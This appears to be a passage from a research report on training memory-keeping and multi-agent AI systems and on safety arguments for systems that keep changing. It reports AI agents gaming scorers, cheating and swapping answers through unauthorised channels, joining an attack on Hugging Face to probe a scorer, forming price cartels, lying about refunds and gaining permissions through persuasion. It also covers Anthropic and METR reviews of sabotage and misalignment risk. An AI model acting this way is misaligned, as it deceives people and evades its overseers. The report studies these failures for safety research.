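Writing tasks by hand also takes a long time. Each of the 60 maths and physics tasks in MemoryArena took an expert 8 to 10 hours, or 480 to 600 hours in total. Generating tasks with a program takes much less work. Memory Gym generated 1,746 shopping episodes from the 144 products reserved for testing.

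But generated histories leave out much of what happens over months of use. A six-session shopping episode allows at most 42 actions. The customer's requests are fixed in advance, and a wrong purchase ends the episode, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes. A fixed script also can't include people who check the agent's work less as they come to trust it, because their trust would depend on how well the agent had done. Simulated staff could react, but the agent might then learn to handle the simulation's quirks instead of real people.

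### Useful memory and safe memory

All these environments reward an agent for remembering things that help with later tasks. A shopping agent that copied every personal detail about the customer into its notes would earn the same reward as one that kept only the relevant preferences. If this training makes an agent more likely to save and use information, it could even increase the leaks that ordinary notes cause.

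*HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems, shows that memory can make an agent more helpful but also more likely to leak private information. With a memory system called HippoRAG, an agent gave helpful answers in 94.8 percent of privacy tasks, compared with 33.9 percent without memory, but it leaked private information in 71.7 percent, compared with 2.9 percent.

Some published work trains some of the skills needed for safe memory. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) rewarded models for disclosing only what suited the context. Training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced improper disclosure and kept the models useful. But deciding what to reveal now is a different skill from deciding what to save for later. *MemPrivacy* (2026) addresses saving, but it uses reinforcement learning to train a filter rather than the agent. The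 filter replaces private details with placeholders before they reach a memory store in the cloud.

*CAPTURE* (2026) trains software to tell whether a note records a real change in a user's preferences or a planted one, and argues that no fixed rule about the note's age or source can do this. But its method was not clearly better than a source-based filter against attackers who adapt. Automatically deleting old notes doesn't solve the problem either, because Motwani found that expiry removed legitimate facts along with planted ones.

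*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) used GRPO to train agents to act safely in tasks with many tool calls, with a language model scoring each attempt as a whole. The same approach might train agents to keep to a limit that somebody set three sessions earlier.

Forgetting on request is harder to define. In *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey of 180 sources, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) distinguish several kinds of evidence that an agent has forgotten a fact: whether it still uses the fact, whether summaries and skills derived from the fact remain, and whether the fact returns after a backup is restored or new notes are written. An agent that never mentions a fact may still have it in a summary. A developer could turn these checks into training rewards.

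A short search of published papers found no multi-session environment that rewards any of these habits. AI companies may have private ones.

### An illustration of safer memory training

In an invented example, an episode covers six sessions in a simulated office. Notes carry over between sessions, but the software clears the context, as in Memory Gym. Most tasks are routine, but some later ones are probes, which test how the agent handles something it learned earlier.

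| Earlier event | Later probe | Safe behaviour | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office manager sets a spending limit of €200 | An order costs €210 | Ask before ordering | The manager has since raised the limit to €250 |
| The finance manager waives second signatures while her deputy is ill | An invoice arrives after the deputy's return | Get a second signature | The deputy is still ill |
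| The agent sees salaries while preparing the payroll | A colleague asks about the budget | Give the total only | The payroll manager asks for one salary |
| A supplier's email gives a new bank account | A payment is due | Confirm the account first | The office manager has already confirmed it |
| An employee asks the agent to forget a clinic appointment | The agent schedules a meeting | Schedule it without using the appointment | The employee mentions the appointment again and asks the agent to avoid it |

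Half of the episodes use the reversed version, in which the agent should go ahead or use what it knows. Otherwise the agent could earn full marks by refusing everything. Harder privacy probes could follow *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents 288 test cases in which no single session reveals a secret but the sessions together do. For instance, one note might record that an employee is away every Tuesday, and another that a clinic sees its patients on Tuesdays.

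A simple score would be

R = U − λ · V

where U is the share of tasks done well, including the reversed versions, V is the share of probes failed, and λ is the size of the penalty. The choice of λ is delicate. With the figures from HEAMS as a rough guide, a penalty of 0.5 would give the agent with HippoRAG a score of 0.59 and the agent without memory 0.32. A penalty of 1 would give them 0.23 and 0.31. A small penalty therefore favours the leaky agent, and a large one favours an agent that remembers nothing.

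An agent that is both helpful and discreet would beat both, but training can reward this behaviour only if the agent sometimes produces it. Training might start from the rule HEAMS tested, under which a language model passes on sensitive memories only when the task clearly needs them. With one memory system, the rule cut the share of tasks with a leak from 57.6 to 31.8 percent.

Rare failures are also hard to train against. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the safety signal fades when all attempts in a group behave alike. If an agent fails a probe 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no failure and provide no training signal for that probe. Developers would need to look for probes that the current model fails more often.

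Software could check forgetting by searching all the agent's files for a unique name attached to the appointment, then searching again two sessions later. A search for exact words misses paraphrases, so an agent could pass by rewording the note. The scheduling task would catch some of these cases. Developers should also keep some kinds of probe out of training and use them only for testing.

### Rewarding plans beyond the current task

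Developers want agents to make small plans, such as leaving a note for a later session. But a reward that covers six sessions also reinforces other actions in session 1 that make later sessions easier.

Suppose the office assistant can spend part of the first session persuading the office manager to give it wider permissions. This lowers its score on the current task by 0.2 points but raises its score in each of the next five sessions by 0.1. An agent trained on each session separately learns not to do this, because the later gains don't count towards the first session's score. When training adds up all six sessions, the persuasion produces a net gain of 0.3 points. Linking sessions therefore brings back the incentive that Krueger and colleagues studied in their news recommenders.

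Developers could give later rewards less weight. If a reward k sessions later counts for γᵏ of its value, the effort to gain permissions is worth

−0.2 + 0.1 · (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)

which is negative when γ is below about 0.71. But with γ = 0.7, a useful note from session 1 that pays off in session 6 keeps only 17 percent of its value. Discounting weakens both incentives because it depends only on when a benefit arrives, not on how the agent obtained it.

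On-policy distillation avoids the direct incentive because the value of each token depends on the teacher's probabilities, not on later success. That may be a stronger reason to use it than the higher scores. But if long-range rewards had taught the teacher to collect permissions, the student could learn the habit by imitation.

So far, this risk has only been inferred from how rewards add up. Luo et al. and Yan et al. measured task success and memory quality, not whether their agents tried to gain influence. Their environments also offer little opportunity for it, because a shopping agent can't change what the customer will ask next. Simulated staff who react to the agent would make training more realistic, but the agent could also try to persuade them. A developer who adds them could include an offer of unnecessary administrator access in session 2 and penalise the agent for accepting it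 without asking. The developer could then test whether the agent looks for other kinds of access that the penalty doesn't cover.

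## Training environments that include other agents

A developer who wants simulated staff to react realistically can let other AI agents play them. The office assistant could then practise before its release with an ordering agent that bargains, makes mistakes and sometimes lies. The developer has four choices to make:

- Who the other agents are. They can be copies of the model in training, older versions of it, models from other companies, or scripted characters like the lying scout in Anthropic's tests.
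- Who learns. Training can change the weights of every agent, or of one agent while the others stay fixed.
- What each agent observes. An assistant that can read the ordering agent's reasoning gets no practice in judging its messages, which are all it will see in use.
- Who gets the reward. Agents can share one score, earn separate scores for their own work, or gain by beating the others.

Other agents can also get into an environment by accident, as happened when OpenAI trained a model while agents were using a shared service as a message board.

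### Partners that learn and partners that are copies

If only one agent learns, its partner is a fixed part of the environment. If both learn, each one's environment keeps changing. Suppose the assistant and the ordering agent can write delivery dates with the day first or the month first, and both earn 1 point if they use the same order. If the ordering agent puts the day first with probability q, the assistant can expect

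q points for day first, and 1 − q points for month first

If q = 0.7, training pushes the assistant towards putting the day first. But if the assistant has put the day first only 30 percent of the time, training pushes the ordering agent towards month first. Each agent is adapting to behaviour that training is changing in the other. With small updates, both drift towards 50 percent, where neither order earns more reward, until chance moves them both towards the same order.

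The pair then agrees on every date and gets a perfect score. A second pair, trained separately, may settle on the opposite order and also get a perfect score. If half of all pairs settle each way, an assistant will agree with one from another pair only half the time. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained with copies of themselves played well together but often badly with agents from separate training runs.

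Training with a variety of partners can help an agent work with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent to play a cooking game with separately trained partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of those partners. The agent worked better with people than one that had trained only with itself.

A date format is harmless, but if every message in training came from a copy with the same goal, the assistant could also learn to assume that messages from other agents are true. The supplier's ordering agent has a different goal, and the assistant would not have learned from that training why the difference matters.

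### One act of help under different rewards

In an invented example, the office assistant and the bookkeeping agent each receive a score for their part of the monthly accounts. When they work separately, the assistant scores 8 and the bookkeeping agent scores 4. If the assistant spends time helping the bookkeeping agent find a missing refund, the assistant's score falls to 6 and the bookkeeping agent's rises to 9.

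| The assistant's reward | Without helping | With helping | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of both scores | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Its own score | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Its own score minus its colleague's | 4 | −3 | −7 |

An assistant rewarded for the total score it shares with a colleague learns to help. If it is rewarded only for its own score, it learns to ignore the colleague, and if it is rewarded for outscoring the colleague, it learns to withhold the refund even when sharing it would not lower its own score.

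Rewarding individual contribution need not discourage help if the developer can measure contribution properly, for example as the team's total minus what the total would have been without the assistant. If the bookkeeping agent would score 4 alone, the assistant's contribution is 12 − 4 = 8 if it doesn't help and 15 − 4 = 11 if it does, so helping gains 3 points again. But the developer has to run or estimate the version without the assistant, which takes a lot of computation for long tasks.

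A shared total score is simpler to calculate, but it becomes a noisy signal in large teams. If N agents' scores vary independently and by the same amount, the standard deviation of the total is √N times that of one score. Training then needs about N times as many episodes to detect the effect of one agent's behaviour.

Anderson expects each scheme to produce its own bad habits. Subagents trained for an orchestrator, the agent that assigns their work, may abandon their own task too readily when a group asks. Limits on message length may also lead them to use shorthand that people can't read. Agents rewarded for their contribution may claim credit they haven't earned or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. Competing agents may try to gain power over each other, and training them to resist manipulation could make them keep pursuing their current goal when a person tries to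 correct it. These are mostly predictions, although the behaviour of deployed and tested models supports some of them.

Another weakness of the table is that its numbers would be the same if the assistant had invented a refund to make the accounts balance and the scorer hadn't noticed. A shared reward teaches agents to help each other in any way the scorer accepts.

### Training the orchestrator alone

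*Kimi K2.5: Visual Agentic Intelligence* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a training method that avoids some of these difficulties. An orchestrator divides a task among subagents that work at the same time, and only the orchestrator is trained. The subagents run on a fixed earlier version of the model, so the orchestrator doesn't have to adapt to changing partners. The training software treats the subagents' answers like tool output, so it doesn't have to work out how much each one contributed to the result.

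The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The first reward term scores the final result. The second rewards starting subagents, because an orchestrator that does everything itself may never discover that delegation works. Alone, the second term would encourage the orchestrator to start subagents with nothing useful to do, so a third term, r_finish, rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result is rewarded.

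On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, K2.5 scored 78.4 percent with a team and 60.6 percent alone. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, using a team raised its score from 72.7 to 79.0. Teams were also up to 4.5 times as fast as K2.5 alone.

These results concern ability and speed. This training can't make the subagents more deferential, since their weights never change. It might still make the orchestrator too trusting, because every subagent it works with during training is cooperative.

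### Did subagent training teach deference?

OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams. A model can use an official collaboration tool to start a few subagents, delegate tasks to them and exchange information with them. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes this training was an important reason agents deferred to one another before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI attributes only the start of unauthorised communication to generalisation from multi-agent training. It treats the agents' readiness to adopt each other's goals as a separate problem, and does not trace it to subagent training.

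The first notes were usually memory aids that agents had left for themselves in shared services. Other agents then found them and began to reply. OpenAI illustrates this with a web address that contains the answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

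Subagent training may have given the agents the idea of swapping answers, but their tasks also rewarded them for continuing. Swapping takes almost no effort and raises both agents' scores, so even strictly separate rewards encourage it. It is therefore hard to say how much of the later behaviour came from training with the tool and how much from rewards for cheating.

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research offers some evidence on deference. An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It judged that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully.

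Some agents did make sacrifices when asked. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that others could learn about the scorer. But it had already seen an answer obtained by cheating, believed this had ruined its chances, and reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed such experiments withdrew from its own experiment minutes before submitting its work, because it risked failing its task. Another agent reasoned that it "should obey collective", which looks more like deference.

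Most of this behavior fits agents that were pursuing their own scores and cooperated because it helped. Deference to other agents probably played a part too. One researcher told METR that training to collaborate could explain why agents treated messages from peers as instructions, but the investigation did not cover the causes in training.

### What Anthropic left out of Opus 4.8

Agents compete with each other in Andon Labs' business simulation Vending-Bench Arena. The instructions in Mythos Preview's Arena test threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests for Anthropic. Even the single-player version includes suppliers that try to exploit the agent, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains.

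Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anderson writes that Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking, but the price-fixing remained. In one case, Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened rivals with price wars if they undercut the agreed prices.

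Opus 4.8 was also much easier to exploit. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 similarly reports that the model did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment but was somewhat less robust to prompt injection before Anthropic added its safeguards.

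These results suggest that the omitted training had taught both useful vigilance and harmful aggression. The comparison can't prove this, because the two models differ in other ways. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the software had to condense its context more than twice as often. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs suspects that it could remember things for longer at that setting. Some of its bad deals may therefore have come from poor memory.

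Opus 4.8's good behaviour may also be fragile. When it turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons. An agent that avoids cartels only because somebody might punish it has less reason to avoid them when nobody is monitoring it.

Later models were aggressive again. Andon Labs says Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could control the competitor's prices. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 earned a record $11,182 while breaking 11 agreements. In the same competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and immediately undercut them. Neither report shows whether Anthropic had restored the training it left out of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's training can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct.

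### Strength without aggression, cooperation without collusion

GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding customers for faulty goods, so an agent can evidently be honest and still bargain hard. But GPT-5.5 also joined price cartels. Cooperation without collusion looks harder to achieve, because a cartel is a form of cooperation that benefits all its members.

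A developer could change that by counting harm to outsiders. In the earlier example of two paper suppliers, raising the price from €13 to €14 earned each supplier an extra €50 a month and cost the offices €100. If each selling agent's reward falls by w for every extra euro the offices pay, the agreement is worth

50 − 100w

to each seller, which is negative when w is above 0.5. In a simulation, the software knows what every customer paid, so an agent can't avoid the penalty by writing more discreet emails. A language model that looks for signs of collusion in messages would be easier to fool, and Anderson warns that training against such a grader could teach agents to collude more subtly. The simple penalty has drawbacks too. It would also discourage a seller from passing on a genuine rise in costs, unless the developer adjusts for that.

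Some published training methods have made teams of agents safer. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) trains attackers to write prompts that make a team misbehave, while training the team's agents to resist them and still do their tasks. To keep training stable, the method compares each agent's result with the average of its own group, so a defender's reward doesn't look poor merely because the attackers have improved. Attacks on the trained teams succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, compared with up to 38.33 percent with other defences. Accuracy on ordinary tasks did not fall, and rose by as much as 3.67 points.

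This is encouraging evidence about hostile prompts, but it doesn't show that the same agents would treat a competitor honestly or refuse a profitable deal at a customer's expense. Han and colleagues came closer to showing that. Their training reduced collusion in a game, though the effect weakened when agents needed few partners to collude.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was building environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to keep to their task and permissions when they meet persuasive agents or find exposed passwords. It reported no results. Such environments would also need many legitimate requests from other agents, or the models could earn the maximum reward by ignoring other agents entirely.

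### Would more variety solve the problem?

Varying the coin's position in training was enough to fix the CoinRun agent, so a natural remedy here is to vary the partners, the tasks and the ways of sharing the reward. An assistant that trains with honest suppliers, liars, rivals and confused colleagues can't rely on a habit that suits only one of them.

But variety can also favour unwanted habits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward for its own sake.

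A simple invented model shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 100 updates, divided equally among K kinds of partner. A trick that works on only one kind gains quickly, and each update with that partner multiplies its odds by e^0.10. Working out what the scorer wants is less effective, multiplying the odds by e^0.02, but it helps with every partner. By the end of training, the odds have grown by

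e^(10/K) for each trick, and e^2 for seeking reward

With one kind of partner, the odds of the trick grow by a factor of e^10, while the odds of seeking reward grow by only e^2. With ten kinds, each trick gets only ten updates, so its odds grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, while the odds of seeking reward still grow by e^2, or about 7.4. The odds of seeking reward grow more than those of any one trick whenever there are more than five kinds of partner.

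The same arithmetic would favor honesty if being honest earned a small advantage with every partner. But scorers make mistakes. In an environment where a lie goes unnoticed and earns points, training weakens honesty but not reward seeking, because a reward-seeking agent lies there. Variety is therefore safer if the developer ensures that good conduct is rewarded in every environment, though more environments mean more scorers to check.

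*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) presents evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

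This supports one part of the prediction, that reward-seeking can spread during training. It doesn't test the effect of varied environments, because the experiment compared earlier and later stages of a single run. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same amount of training, one in a few environments and the other in many, and measure both with Højmark and colleagues' method.

Reward-seeking is a particular concern when multiple agents interact because it can give otherwise unconnected agents a common interest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had different tasks, but nearly all of them sought information about how the same scorer worked. Most had already obtained the correct answer to their own task by cheating. They continued because they expected the scorer to check how they had found the answer as well, but OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked this.

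## What a safety argument from training must add when the system keeps changing

Suppose a developer has built all of these environments and its model behaves well in them. A simple safety case for the office assistant would be that the developer trained the model to behave well and it passed a broad set of tests before release, so it will behave well at the firm. Besides the gaps in the tests' coverage, if the system keeps changing, the developer never tested the version of the assistant that answers a payment request in June.

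Until recently, developers could test a model, correct what they found and then freeze the weights, so they made the last changes to its behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention one odd finding, a model that talked more about goblins after training rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. Once an assistant keeps notes or learns from feedback, a firm's daily use keeps changing its behavior, and the developer may never see a side effect like this.

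Ideally, a developer would test the system after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and differently for each user. A developer could still restore much of the safety argument by adding a limit on how much the system may change, repeated tests, evidence from long histories of use, and conditions under which the safety claim no longer applies.

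### A limit on how far the system may move

The firm could limit the size or the content of the assistant's memory. A size limit alone proves little, because a single line about second signatures could cause a wrong payment. To limit content, the firm might let the assistant save facts and preferences but keep all permissions in a file that only the office manager can edit. The assistant would then be somewhat less useful, since it could no longer learn about a new exception from the finance manager.

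For weights, the obvious limit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the tested model. But rare failures barely affect this measure. If an update raises the failure rate from q to p and changes nothing else, the divergence is

D = q · ln(q / p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

If the failure rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, D is about 0.0007, compared with 0.46 in the earlier example, where refusals fell from 99 to 60 percent. Even a cap of 0.01 on D would let the failure rate rise from 0.01 to about 1 percent. A cap tight enough to prevent that would probably also prevent most useful learning, so a developer who allows updates still has to test the results.

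### What repeated tests cost

The developer can test a snapshot, a frozen copy of the changed system. If the snapshot fails in a share p of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing weekly would take 156,000 trials a year, which would cost $156,000 at an assumed $1 per trial, for one assistant in a firm of forty people. Another firm's assistant would need its own tests because it has different notes.

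Even a good system will often fail such a test. An assistant whose true failure rate is 0.05 percent, half the limit, has a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

Extra assumptions can reduce the number of trials:

| Assumption | Test schedule | Trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| None about how the system changes | 3,000 every week | 156,000 |
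| The failure rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a week | 6,000 every five weeks | About 62,000 |
| The failure rate stays the same for four weeks | 3,000 every four weeks | 39,000 |
| Failures are at least 20 times as common in the tests as in ordinary work | 150 every week | 7,800 |

In the second row, 6,000 clean trials put the rate below 0.05 percent, and five weeks of the fastest permitted rise could bring it to 0.1 percent. The developer would need evidence that the rate can't rise faster than that, which a loose cap on divergence can't provide. Assuming a constant rate is harder to defend, since the tests are meant to find out whether the rate has changed.

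Harder tests save the most, but someone has to establish the factor of 20. The developer could estimate it from past failures if new failures resemble them. A test full of tempting payment requests may provoke many more spending errors than ordinary work does and still miss every salary leak.

The trials also have to be independent. If a developer writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, and the assistant always handles all ten versions alike, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300, so the upper bound is 1 percent.

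### Testing where the system could go

Weekly tests detect a change after it has happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trajectory-centred evaluation, which studies how a system's behaviour develops over a long series of experiences. Much of this work can happen before release:

1. Evaluators put copies of the system in a sandbox and give them many sessions of work. The evaluators can script the requests, use simulated people who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next.
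2. The copies receive feedback and learn as they would in use, through memory, weights or both.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend learning and test each copy's capabilities and propensities, so that the tests don't change the system.
4. They use the results to train a forecasting program. It takes a system's current state and its expected inputs, and predicts how the system will behave later.

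Al-Tawaha and colleagues did part of this for memory with their read-only snapshots. Trajectory-centred evaluation would also cover weight updates and people who respond to what the system does. The sandbox runs would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how easily an attacker could cause it. The forecasts would help a developer decide which deployed assistants to test first.

Forecasting works only if similar systems with similar experiences stay similar. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning agents could be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose a difference between two assistants doubles every week, and a forecast becomes useless once the difference has grown 32-fold. The forecast then lasts five weeks. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would add only about 3.3 weeks, because log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3.

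A system may also have several attractors, stable patterns of behaviour that it settles into depending on its history. One copy of the office assistant might settle into asking permission for everything, and another into approving whatever looks routine. Even if every copy in the sandbox settles into good behaviour, a rare history could still lead another copy into a different pattern. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied behaved safely until about its sixtieth conversation, so a sandbox test that stopped at fifty would have missed the change.

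Nobody knows how common chaos or multiple attractors are in deployed agents. Tests can demonstrate chaos with one pair of diverging runs, but they cannot rule it out everywhere, however many runs are stable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to evaluate. Some update rules are contractive, meaning differences between two copies shrink over time. A developer could also stop an agent from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or return it to an earlier state when it becomes unpredictable. These choices would sacrifice some learning, and a company under commercial pressure may not make them voluntarily.

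### Evidence from long real histories

A simulated history can be as long as a real one but lack the connections between events that make real histories difficult. The February note matters because a deputy was ill, a manager left and the staff stopped reading drafts. With the firm's permission, a developer could instead copy the assistant's memory in June and test the copy.

The number of firms tested matters as well as the number of trials. In the earlier example, one firm in ten had an assistant that failed in 1 percent of sessions, and the other firms' assistants never failed. Running 3,000 trials on one randomly chosen firm's assistant would have a 10 percent chance of finding the problem. Running 100 trials at each of 30 randomly chosen firms would raise the chance to 86 percent.

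Such evidence raises privacy problems because the memory contains salaries, contracts and clinic appointments. It is also slow to collect, and the developer may have released another model by the time a six-month history has accumulated. The developer could give the old notes to the new model, but that would test the model with notes it had no part in creating. The sample may also make the assistants look better than they are, since firms that had serious trouble with theirs probably switched them off before June.

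### When the claim should lapse

A safety case can specify when it stops applying. For the office assistant, the claim might cover one model with up to 500 notes and a fixed set of tools, for three months. If the firm gave the assistant access to its bank account, the claim would lapse until someone had tested the new arrangement. In the meantime, the firm would need a fallback, such as the January version of the assistant, which has no information from the past five months.

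Published risk assessments already contain conditions of this kind, although the conditions mostly concern new models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a claim that covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models "within a specified scope of applicability". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns a February 2026 claim about Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. This second claim did not cover the more capable Mythos Preview, which arrived in April, and METR thought the report did not adequately support the claim even for the models it did cover.

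A lapse condition also needs a way to tell when it has been met. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI improving itself may become a concern once AI has doubled the pace of progress, and judged that it had not yet done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

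A developer can renew its safety argument on a regular schedule instead of waiting for a new model. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic publishes its assessment every three to six months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public release. Regular reviews can cover internal models and changes after release, though a few months may still be too long between reviews. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months.

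### Anthropic's argument and METR's reply

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is one of the most detailed public attempts at such an argument. It covers models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. It concerns catastrophic harm, such as a model tampering with safety research, so it contains little about whether an office assistant would keep a salary confidential.

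Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only with particular inputs. A severe failure that occurred only after months of accumulated notes would be context-dependent. In Anthropic's February report, "limited context-dependent misalignment" was one finding within the alignment assessment. By August, the company had made context-dependent misalignment the subject of a separate claim.

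Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" for four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately produced misaligned models, the way it trained its current models, and its tests of them. It considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that the specific training processes produced unknown pervasive misalignment, and reaches the stronger conclusion by combining all four reasons.

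Anthropic claims only that the expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment is low, which could be true even if such misalignment exists. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that examines each claim in the argument, explains that the reasons for this claim resemble those for the claim about pervasive misalignment but are weaker, because rarer behaviour is harder to find. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. It acknowledges that some forms of this misalignment may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect".

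Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic said the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low".

METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did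 neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic and METR disagree less about the level of risk than about how much the evidence on alignment can support. Anthropic also relies on limited capability in its claim about context-dependent misalignment, but it gives its evidence from training and alignment tests more weight than METR does. METR's position seems better supported for agents with long memories, since tests before release can't include the histories those agents will later accumulate.

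A safety argument that relies on a system's limited capability stops holding as models improve. It can also weaken between releases, because an agent that saves useful methods may gain abilities it lacked when the developer tested it. Limited capability offers little reassurance about the office assistant even now, since paying the wrong invoice takes very little skill.
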